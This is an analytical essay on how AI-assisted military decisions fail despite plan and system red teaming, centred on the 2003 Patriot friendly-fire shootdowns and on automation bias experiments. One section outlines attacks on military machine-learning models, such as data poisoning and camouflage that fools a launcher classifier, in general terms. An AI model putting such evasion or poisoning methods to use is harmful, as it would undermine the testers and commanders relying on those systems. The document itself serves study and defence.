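# AI-assisted military decision failures that reviews of plans and tests of systems can both miss

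## What the two kinds of red team examine

AI-assisted military decision-making is the use of software to help people in armed forces find targets, identify aircraft, judge threats and choose between courses of action. Before armed forces rely on such software, or on a plan that depends on it, they try to find out how it could fail. One long-standing method is red teaming, in which a commander or agency appoints a group to attack its own side's work to find its faults before an enemy does. A plan-focused (or analytic) red team challenges the assumptions and reasoning in a staff's plan, while a system-focused (or technical) red team attacks hardware, software or an AI model to find weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

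A decision can also go wrong because of how someone used the AI system, even when the plan is sound and the system works as its makers intended. Whether both kinds of red team miss such failures depends first on what each examines.

### Decision-support systems and levels of control

A decision-support system is software that classifies, ranks or recommends, and leaves a person to accept or reject the result. In a headquarters, such a system might search drone video for vehicles that look like rocket launchers, rank them by urgency and suggest which artillery battery should fire. An analyst may check the vehicles it finds, a targeting officer requests a strike on one, and a commander approves the request. At a missile battery the chain is shorter, and the person at the console may act on a recommendation that no one else has seen.

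Official definitions of AI cover much more than systems that give advice. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets US rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards objectives set by people. It therefore helps to distinguish three levels of control. Under manual control, a person does the task and the machine at most supplies data. Under supervisory control, the machine runs the process while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Under full autonomy, the machine decides and acts without human intervention.

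Decision support is close to manual control. If an officer using it does nothing, no attack takes place, whereas under supervisory control an automatic missile battery may fire unless its supervisor intervenes. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds has full authority on paper but is doing something closer to supervising.

Decision-support software now includes general-purpose commercial models as well as purpose-built systems. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, described a project, GenAI.mil, to give leading commercial AI models to three million civilian and military personnel. A staff officer who asks one of these models to compare two courses of action is using a decision-support system, even if nobody calls it one.

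### What counts as a red team

The broadest official account is still the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The board advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its task force gave the name to any team that an organisation sets up to challenge that same organisation's plans, programmes and assumptions, and sorted such teams into three types by the role they play:

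- Surrogate adversaries act as the enemy, for example as the opposing force in an exercise or as intruders in a computer network.
- Devil's advocates criticise assumptions, strategies and projects, and sometimes propose alternatives.
- Advisory boards and similar groups, often people with senior experience elsewhere, offer a judgement independent of the organisation's normal processes.

This typology cuts across the split between plans and systems. A surrogate adversary can test a plan in a wargame or a machine in a network. The board's examples fall on both sides. In a US Navy programme dating from the early 1970s, specialists studied a system, working out from physical principles how the Soviet Union might put American missile submarines at risk. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld challenged an estimate, going through the same data as the intelligence agencies and reaching different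 conclusions about the missile threat. For finding blind spots, what a team examines matters more than the role it plays, because it can find faults only in what it examines.

The board's chairman called the department's record with red teams "mixed at best". One of the board's cases was Millennium Challenge, a 2002 experiment that was supposed to allow the opposing force some free play. The task force judged that the organisers controlled events so closely that free play became impossible. Red-teaming terms have also remained loosely defined. *Playing the Bad Guy* (2010), a Virginia Tech study of four American red teams, reported a need for common terms and standards.

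### Plan-focused red teams

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (third edition, 2021) has the clearest definition: a red team exists to subject an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge". The ministry distinguishes a red team from a red cell, whose members adopt an adversary's viewpoint. NATO calls much the same practice alternative analysis, and based it largely on the handbook's previous edition. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a doctrine note, *Command Red Team*, in May 2016. The excerpt in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* commends red teams as a check on groupthink and complacency.

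Formal teams take time to assemble, so in the 2021 British edition the ministry now also promotes a "red team mindset", a set of quick techniques that any staff member can apply under time pressure. The ministry still prefers a separate team for the slower, formal exercises, which can take several hours.

The Defense Science Board wanted red team members with relevant expertise, an unusual professional or cultural perspective, imagination, or a taste for critical analysis, whether from inside or outside the organisation. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, found that most US Army red teamers work in intelligence sections and argued for a wider mix that would include reservists, non-commissioned officers and civilian experts. An Army database listed 235 red-team positions across the active force, National Guard and Reserve in September 2024, and the Army had stopped funding its red-teaming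 school at Fort Leavenworth three years earlier. A brigade or battalion plan may well go into effect without any trained red teamer having read it.

The team works from the staff's planning papers: the mission, the intelligence estimate, the list of facts and assumptions, and the competing courses of action. It can join at any step but usually does so at the war game, when the staff plays each course of action against a thinking enemy. The Forge, an Australian defence website, reports that British, American and NATO planning doctrine all promote red teaming or alternative analysis at this stage, while the Australian process leaves it out.

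Three techniques give the flavour of the work.

- **Key assumptions check.** The team writes out every assumption in the plan, including those the planners never wrote down. For each one it asks why anybody believes it, what would make it false, and what would happen to the operation in that case. If the operation would collapse, the staff needs a branch plan, meaning a prepared alternative.
- **Devil's advocacy.** One member argues against the favoured course of action, whether or not that member believes the argument. Oren values this mainly for exposing beliefs that have led a staff to a rushed conclusion.
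- **Imagining that the plan has failed.** The leader announces that the operation has taken place and gone badly, and each person writes down why before anyone speaks. The psychologist Gary Klein named this a premortem. People who would hesitate to criticise a superior's plan find it easier to explain a failure that everyone is pretending has already happened.

All of these are remedies for biased thinking. *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* (Kardos and Dexter, 2017), written by two Australian defence scientists, puts the number of known biases and mental shortcuts at more than 200. It focuses on those most relevant to military and security work, including confirmation bias (reading all evidence as support for what one already thinks) and the bandwagon effect (going along with the group). Plan-focused red teamers therefore know a good deal about how people misjudge information,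 but they usually have in mind planners working some time before anyone fires a weapon.

A red team that reviews plans produces advice, typically in a briefing or short paper. The team points out weak assumptions and enemy options that the staff neglected, and may suggest an alternative course of action. The commander can ignore the advice. The Defense Science Board listed common reasons it has no effect: the bureaucracy captures the team, the team is too far removed from the decision to be heard, or it has so little contact with the planners that they dismiss it as another outside critic.

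### System-focused red teams

The official definition of a cyber red team is more exact, since these teams break into networks the armed forces depend on. The Department of Defense's Instruction 8585.01, *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), defines one as a group of military, civilian or contractor staff authorized to emulate a potential adversary's attack on a mission or capability and to demonstrate what the attack would do to operations. The National Security Agency certifies each team, and US Cyber Command accredits it.

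The instruction gives every team three roles. As an acquisition tester, the team attacks a system that the department is still buying, coordinating with the test agency or programme office and sometimes openly with the system's owners. As an operational vulnerability assessor, it attacks a live network, and only a few "trusted agents" know what it is doing. As an aggressor, it plays the cyber enemy in an exercise, at a pace that suits the units in training. Depending on the role, the team may start with the owner's full cooperation or with little more than a target and rules of engagement.

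Red teams that test systems mainly use two techniques, penetration testing and adversary emulation, which people often confuse. In penetration testing, the team looks for any way in, such as an unpatched server, a weak password or a maintenance laptop that someone plugs into two networks. In adversary emulation, the team limits itself to a particular opponent's tools and habits to see how far that opponent would get. The Department of Defense instruction covers radio links, control systems and weapons as well as ordinary networks, so a team may test the computer inside a missile launcher.

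Guidance in this area is recent and still changing. In *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, Jamison (2026) reported in March 2026 on a new manual for cyber testing during development. The Department of War released a revised *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) the same month to match the manual.

An attacker has more ways to attack a machine-learning model than conventional software, because the model's behaviour comes from training data instead of hand-written rules. *DoD Manual 5000.101* therefore requires testers of survivability and lethality to include attacks on the model itself. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data used to build or check the model. In evasion, the attacker changes the model's input instead of its software, for example by using a patterned tarpaulin to make the model classify a launcher as a lorry. The manual also names interrogation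 (querying the model to learn about it) and extraction (retrieving specific information or features). Testers cannot try every input. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives several reasons, among them that a small change in input can alter the output and that some models are too opaque for anyone to predict which changes will do so.

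The 2024 manual as issued has a sizeable gap because the Department of Defense excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The excluded systems include the kind of model now available through GenAI.mil.

A cyber red team reports the vulnerabilities it found, how it exploited them and any effects on the mission. The system's owner must then draw up a plan for when and how to correct each finding. This process is more binding than the plan-focused team's briefing, and it works best for faults an engineer can fix.

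### One strike, two reviews

Suppose a division headquarters expects to fight across a wooded valley and has a model that searches drone video for mobile rocket launchers. When the model finds one, the screen shows a still picture, a confidence score and a recommended artillery battery. A targeting officer accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the commander approves any strike.

The system-focused red team examines the software months earlier, while the programme office is still buying it. The team reads network diagrams, the model's documentation and a description of the training data. It checks whether an intruder could forge the drone feed or tamper with the training images, and whether camouflage could fool the model. For example, the team might get forged video through the data link and find a camouflage net that cuts the model's recall (the share of real launchers it finds) from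 90 to 40 per cent. Engineers would then secure the link and retrain the model. The team doesn't observe targeting officers using the software on a night shift, because its task is to find out what an attacker could do to the software.

The plan-focused red team arrives a few days before the operation and reads the draft order, the intelligence estimate and the list of assumptions. One assumption is that civilians have left the valley, and the team asks how anyone knows this. Its devil's advocate argues that the enemy will put out decoys to make the artillery reveal itself. In the premortem, somebody writes "we hit a civilian truck", and the staff adds a no-fire area around the village. The plan mentions the model in one line, as a means of finding launchers. The team accepts the performance figures in the model's test report, much as it accepts the stated range of the guns.

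On the second night, a timber lorry drives along the edge of the wood, outside the no-fire area. Nobody has tampered with anything. The model mistakes the logs for launch tubes, as it occasionally does, and gives a score of 0.91. This is the officer's thirtieth recommendation of the shift. The officer on the previous shift had noticed logging traffic on that road but never passed this on. Ten seconds of video would have shown the logs. The officer on duty accepts the recommendation, the commander approves it, and the battery fires.

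The order was reasonable and the software performed within its measured error rate. The strike was a sociotechnical failure, which arises from the interaction of people, machines, procedures and organisation. Several things may have gone wrong at the console, separately or together. The officer may have relied on the recommendation instead of checking it (automation bias). The officer may also have overestimated the model's reliability at night in woodland (poor trust calibration). Thirty recommendations may have left too little time to check each one. The warning about logging traffic was also lost in a handoff between shifts.

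The thesis to test is that both kinds of red team miss these four sorts of failure, because one examines the planners' reasoning, the other examines the machine under attack, and neither examines a person using the machine. Support for it has to come from experiments and real incidents, not an invented story. The most important incidents are those in which US Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The official definitions don't settle whether the thesis is right. The British one is broad enough to include how a staff intends to use its software, and a cyber red team playing the aggressor in an exercise does meet live users. Operational testers, who try out a system with typical users before it enters service, provide another check. The Department of Defense manual on AI testing tells them to evaluate whether those users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

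## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its crews twice shot down aircraft on their own side. A battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado on 23 March, killing both men aboard, and a battery in Iraq destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The military calls such mistakes fratricide.

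Patriot's computer applied criteria that people had programmed into it, so it was much simpler than a model that learns to recognise launchers from video. The Department of Defense's broad definition of AI would still cover it. Patriot crews also had to accept or reject a computer's identification with very little time to check it, which is the task at issue here.

### What the crew controlled in each mode

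A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, where two soldiers sit at screens in a compartment on a truck. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it and a symbol appears on a digital map of the sky. One level up, an officer called the tactical director coordinates several batteries from the battalion's Information and Coordination Central.

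John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects and helps to prepare a shot, but an operator must authorise the launch. A crew that has doubts can wait while it checks. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so the missile launches if the crew waits. In both modes, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

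The crew had few choices in automatic mode. They could switch back to semi-automatic, or take the launchers off ready status so that no missile could be fired. They mostly couldn't change one part of the computer's engagement logic and leave the rest running. Hawley calls the missing controls "decision leverage points" and regards their absence as the system's major problem. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes the switch to automatic as trading control, meaning that the operator hands a whole task to the computer and then has to judge when to take it back.

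One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode derived from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept missiles at the edge of space in the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart, and Hawley's early studies found its logic too brittle for use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode.

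In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an engagement. The Army was delighted with the results, but they were doubtful. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* recounts that the Army first claimed Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then lowered its count of warheads destroyed to 24, and that some outside analysts put the figure near zero.

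According to the Defense Science Board (2005), whose task force reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq, the system's job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, and batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of testing, asked the Los Angeles Times why Patriots were shooting at aircraft when no Iraqi aircraft were flying. Both crews fired because they believed their targets were missiles.

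### The Tornado

Most public information about the Tornado comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the RAF board of inquiry. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot shot it down at 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, when it was still 22 March in London, so accounts differ on the date.

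The pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet when the aircraft's flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the types Iraq was known to have.

The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no answer. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the rules of engagement allowed self-defence, so the crew fired.

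Identification failed for two separate reasons. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's was not. Ground crew had tested it successfully before engine start and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. The board rejected some early press accounts that had blamed the dead airmen for leaving the transponder off. The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes.

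The battery probably lacked the codes partly because it was isolated. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery that had proper voice and data links. The board thought this might have made it harder to get the codes, and that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. If so, the back-up code and the airspace picture from headquarters, which look like independent safeguards, may have failed for the same reason.

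The Tornado's crew did nothing wrong. They followed the published procedures for height and speed on the return to base, but whoever wrote them had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles would fly. There was also a procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the crew didn't know theirs had failed, so it could not help them.

Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, perhaps from the object's first appearance and from its classification as a threat, but neither account explains how its figure was reached. A crew might have time to radio the neighbouring battery in a minute, but could do little more than read the screen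 in ten seconds.

The board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited to fire. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised recognising generic threats instead of spotting false alarms. The ministry's summary doesn't specify the battery's operating mode, though it describes people deciding to fire and then firing.

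### The F-16

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the other battery thought it had detected, and damaged the radar without hurting anyone. The Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* (2003) includes the first explanation from US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, that everyone involved had acted "according to their training". *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review* on software and military accidents, says the pilot destroyed the whole battery, but the earlier reports describe lesser damage.

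The Defense Science Board concluded that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. It is unclear whether the battery's crew was about to fire. *Machine Failing* reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft often enough that many pilots feared flying near them.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Taking the batteries out of automatic mode would have slowed their response to ballistic missiles, so, as Hawley recounts, commanders had them keep the computer in automatic and put the launchers on standby. The computer could still track and select targets, but it could not launch a missile until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In practice, if the computer had already selected a target, returning a launcher to ready would fire a missile.

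By then, Patriot units had spent weeks seeing false tracks, which showed missiles that did not exist. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes the problem from inside the battalion later involved in the shootdown. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, was living with the unit in Kuwait before the invasion. Soldiers told his team that they had just nearly shot down a Navy F-18, and that an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, had thrown open the command post door and shouted at them not to fire. An internal Army report recorded that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise on them.

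Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Central Command's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, where operators also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front detected the same object and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the others more believable, and operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident" that a missile was coming.

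Riggs had left the unit by then, and his account of the shootdown relies on unnamed sources. They told him that the forward battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position, and that the symbol looked unlike any false track the crew had seen.

According to Hawley, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the batteries should prepare, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and he either didn't know this or had forgotten it under pressure. The first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. Hawley thinks that there was no ballistic missile and that radar interference had created the track. The Patriot missile switched on its own seeker as it neared the expected target, detected no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18.

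Larry Lewis, of the research organisation CNA, gives a different ending in *AI Safety* (2019). He writes that the system recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". He mentions the case only briefly, but he had briefed the Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot, so his version deserves some weight.

| Account | What was on the screens | What caused the launch |
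|---|---|---|
| Central Command, in the Washington Post | An aircraft that two batteries and the command centre took for a missile | The command centre's order to launch two missiles |
| Hawley | A false track from radar interference | An order to make launchers ready while the batteries were in automatic mode |
| Riggs | A credible missile symbol, with launch and impact points | An order to bring the launchers up, which led to an automated launch of two missiles |
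| Lewis | An aircraft that the system misidentified as a ballistic missile | An operator's approval of the system's recommendation |

The first three accounts can mostly be reconciled. With the batteries in automatic mode, an order to make the launchers ready was in effect an order to fire, whatever the officer intended, and an official summary could easily have described it that way. Lewis's version is harder to reconcile with the others because automatic mode needs no approval to fire. The main failure was a misunderstanding about who or what controlled the launch if Hawley is right, and a failure to check if Lewis is.

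Operators could press a tab to see a track's speed, which would normally distinguish a missile from an aircraft. Riggs's sources said that the Patriot missiles had launched before anyone at the forward battery could do so. The check might also have failed. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" with the trajectory of a ballistic missile, and a ghost might have shown a missile's speed as well.

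The response of a neighbouring battery makes me-too errors look less inevitable. According to Riggs, officers about 100 miles to the south saw the other F/A-18 change on screen from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they were further from the apparent threat and had more time, so they held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, officers at the battery at the centre of the shootdown saw fifteen apparent missiles on screen at once. They had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

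### Eleven engagements

US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements during the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley therefore puts the fratricide rate at 18 per cent. *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent, or three out of twelve, by counting the F-16 incident as an engagement. The lower figure is better for judging Patriot crews, because in the F-16 incident it was the pilot who fired.

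The Defense Science Board called Patriot a substantial success at its main task, missile defence. It found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and it rated eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life.

But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile engaged. The radars of some 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The task force pointed out that with so many observations, even a very small error rate could produce a shootdown. The Army had prepared its crews to expect heavy missile attacks, but they mostly saw friendly aircraft.

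### Faulty equipment, poor links or crew error

The simplest explanation is that the identification equipment failed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that Central Command gave this as the reason for the Tornado's loss. The Defense Science Board's task force found that Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly throughout the war and in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had gathered the support to fix it.

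This explanation is strong but incomplete for the Tornado. The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown. But some transponders will fail in any large air campaign, and this failure was fatal only because the criteria were so broad and the rules of engagement so permissive. Caplin (2004), the British minister who announced the findings, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and the board listed eight contributory factors. The explanation is much weaker for the F/A-18, because if the track was a ghost, there was no transponder to reply.

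The second suspected cause on the Defense Science Board's list is poor data links. The task force found that the links between Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft, and the means of matching one sensor's tracks to another's, were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that these systems routinely shared data. This could leave a battery largely on its own. The explanation fits the Tornado shootdown well, since the Patriot crew lacked even their normal connection to headquarters.

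This explanation fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well, at least in its simple form. Two batteries and a command centre were sharing information, and this made things worse. All three relied on the same type of radar, so their agreement was poor evidence that the missile was real. A better link between Patriot units would only have spread the mistake faster, though a link to a different kind of sensor might have exposed it.

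Crew error is another explanation. An Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because, in its view, he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators had also found violations of standard launch procedures, though the official summary gave no details. Nobody was disciplined for either shootdown, and Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case.

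Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted. He accused the board of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once one knows it, and argued that both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubted that the crew knew for certain what they had hit. The neighbouring battery's restraint is some evidence against his view, because it shows that Patriot officers could question a track even under orders to fire. But those officers had more time, which was probably the most important difference.

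The third shortfall the Defense Science Board identified was the way the Army had designed Patriot to operate. Its procedures, displays and software relied on automatic operation, and its crews were trained to trust them. That approach would have suited defense against a massed missile attack, but it was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. The task force wanted operators to have more control. Of the shortfalls the board identified, this one is closest to the explanation that Hawley's laboratory developed in much more detail.

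### The Army Research Laboratory's causal model

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how the Army had got into a position where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than have them reconstructed again. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

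The model they produced, which Hawley published in 2007, is a causal chain that starts years before the war:

1. **Undisciplined automation.** Designers automated whatever they could and left the operators to deal with the rest. Nobody worked out exactly what "the rest" was, or whether people could do it.
2. **Unacknowledged faults.** Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the information never reached the crews' training or procedures.
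3. **A culture of trust.** After 1991, Patriot units learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Users went on believing that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles.
4. **Rote training and inexperienced crews.** Units practised drills until they could perform them smoothly, and took smooth drills as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.
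5. **Automation misuse.** By the time the war began, crews were primed to accept the computer's classification without checking it.

Over some 25 years, the Army added automation to Patriot to deal with faster and more varied threats, and crews gradually went from operating the system to supervising it. Their training, procedures and job assignments changed little. Hawley concluded in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that poorly trained operators using heavily automated equipment can amount to a fully automatic system, even if the Army insists that a person is in control.

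Several links in this chain are well supported. The RAF board described Patriot training in almost the same words, although it had shared information with the American investigators, so the two findings are not fully independent. The Army's own board criticised the reliance on rote drills. Hawley had also warned of these same problems in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. His early warning makes his analysis more credible than one invented after the event, though it also gave him a stake in being right.

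The model explains less well why these two crews fired on these two nights. Every Patriot unit had the same software and similar training and culture, yet some saw false missiles and held fire. Hawley accepts a version of this limit, arguing that specialists can predict the kinds of error people will make with automation but are very poor at predicting how many or when. The model is best read as an explanation of why some crew was likely to make such a shootdown.

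*Machine Failing* traces the shootdowns further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Raytheon won a contract to modernise Patriot's software in 1985. It developed the software in a fixed sequence, from requirements to design to testing, and soldiers tried it only near the end, when changes were expensive. On this view, more experienced operators could not have reduced the risk by much, because the identification problems left them too little time and information. That seems too pessimistic given the battery that held fire, but it is a fair warning against expecting training to make up for a bad design.

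### What remains classified or uncertain

The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the public has only a short summary. The Army's board of inquiry reports are classified too. Hawley read them and quotes phrases from them, so readers have to rely on his selection.

Some facts about the shootdowns may never be recovered. The Defense Science Board's task force said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. According to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 was working, which would make an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on that case, and its summary did not explain how operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. It is still unclear whether the track was a misread aircraft or a ghost, and Hawley has described it both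 ways.

The main uncertainties about the Tornado shootdown are how long the crew had, which mode the battery was in, and the exact transponder fault, which the RAF board could only infer.

### The safeguards that followed

After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

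The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley's article in the Armed Forces Journal explains that the feature stops automatic launches while keeping the launchers at ready status, and that an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. An order to ready the launchers therefore no longer acts as an order to fire. The Army also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the system's classifications, though Hawley found that the Army had not made the training much longer.

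To reduce the risk of fratricide, later Army doctrine also requires crews to use manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, Kelsey Atherton reports in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Crews can use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The rule therefore protects a friendly aircraft only if the computer has classified it as an aircraft. In 2003, the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

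## Automation bias: following the machine instead of checking it

Patriot's Weapon Safe feature now requires an operator to consent to each engagement. This prevents a mistake only if the operator checks the track before consenting, for example by looking at its speed or calling a neighbouring battery. Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking it. Much of the evidence comes from cockpits and hospitals, and researchers have only recently measured the bias in people training to be officers.

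### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is a behavior that can occur whatever people believe about the machine. An officer who thinks a system is mediocre can still accept everything it recommends at four in the morning.

The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. An analyst who stops watching drone video because a model is supposed to flag any rocket launcher commits an omission error when the model misses one. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because, unlike a mistaken strike, a missed launcher gives nobody a reason to investigate until it fires.

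Accepting wrong advice is not always automation bias. Suppose a model is right on 95 of every 100 vehicles it flags, while a targeting officer looking at the same still pictures would be right on 80. If the officer has nothing else to go on, the best policy is to accept every recommendation, even though five in a hundred will be wrong.

If the officer has ten seconds of video for each vehicle, enough to expose nine in ten of the model's mistakes, checking all hundred would take about 17 minutes and prevent four or five wrong strikes. An officer who has those 17 minutes but accepts the recommendations without checking them is relying on the model too much, even in the 95 cases where it is right.

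More generally, a check is worth making when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal this, L is the harm from acting on wrong advice, and c is the cost of checking, including the cost of delay. For a Patriot crew who think a missile is coming at them, c may include their own lives. This is why it is hard to prove automation bias from a single accident. Investigators know that the advice was wrong, but whether the operator should have checked depends on how p, q and c looked beforehand.

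Experimenters get round this by collecting many decisions. Often they have people answer alone, show them the machine's advice and let them answer again. Anyone who starts with the right answer and changes it to the machine's wrong one has made a commission error. When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far people move:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

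If an analyst first counts 40 vehicles in a convoy, the software counts 60 and the analyst settles on 50, the analyst has moved half of the way towards the software's count, a weight of 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite earlier work in which people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average, and a study of general practitioners who moved 54 per cent of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. A high weight is a bias only if the advice didn't justify it.

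### The 1999 experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing the same simulated flying task with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this experiment and four others, gives the details.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the map and gauges were always accurate but the aid was not.

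The aid gave no prompt on six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). On another six events, the aid recommended something that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed this advice an average of 3.92 times (65 per cent). Only one student followed none of the six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

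Despite these figures, students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.7 correct responses over all 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They averaged about eleven more correct responses on the events where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. The published abstract reports that students without automation out-performed those who had it, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed.

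Automation bias is easy to miss in testing. Students without the aid caught nearly all of the six unannounced events, while students with it caught about three in five. Total scores would not have revealed this problem to a buyer, because they correctly showed that the aid helped overall. An engineer who tested the aid by itself would have found a dozen faults in a hundred events, but might reasonably have assumed that students with accurate gauges would catch most of them.

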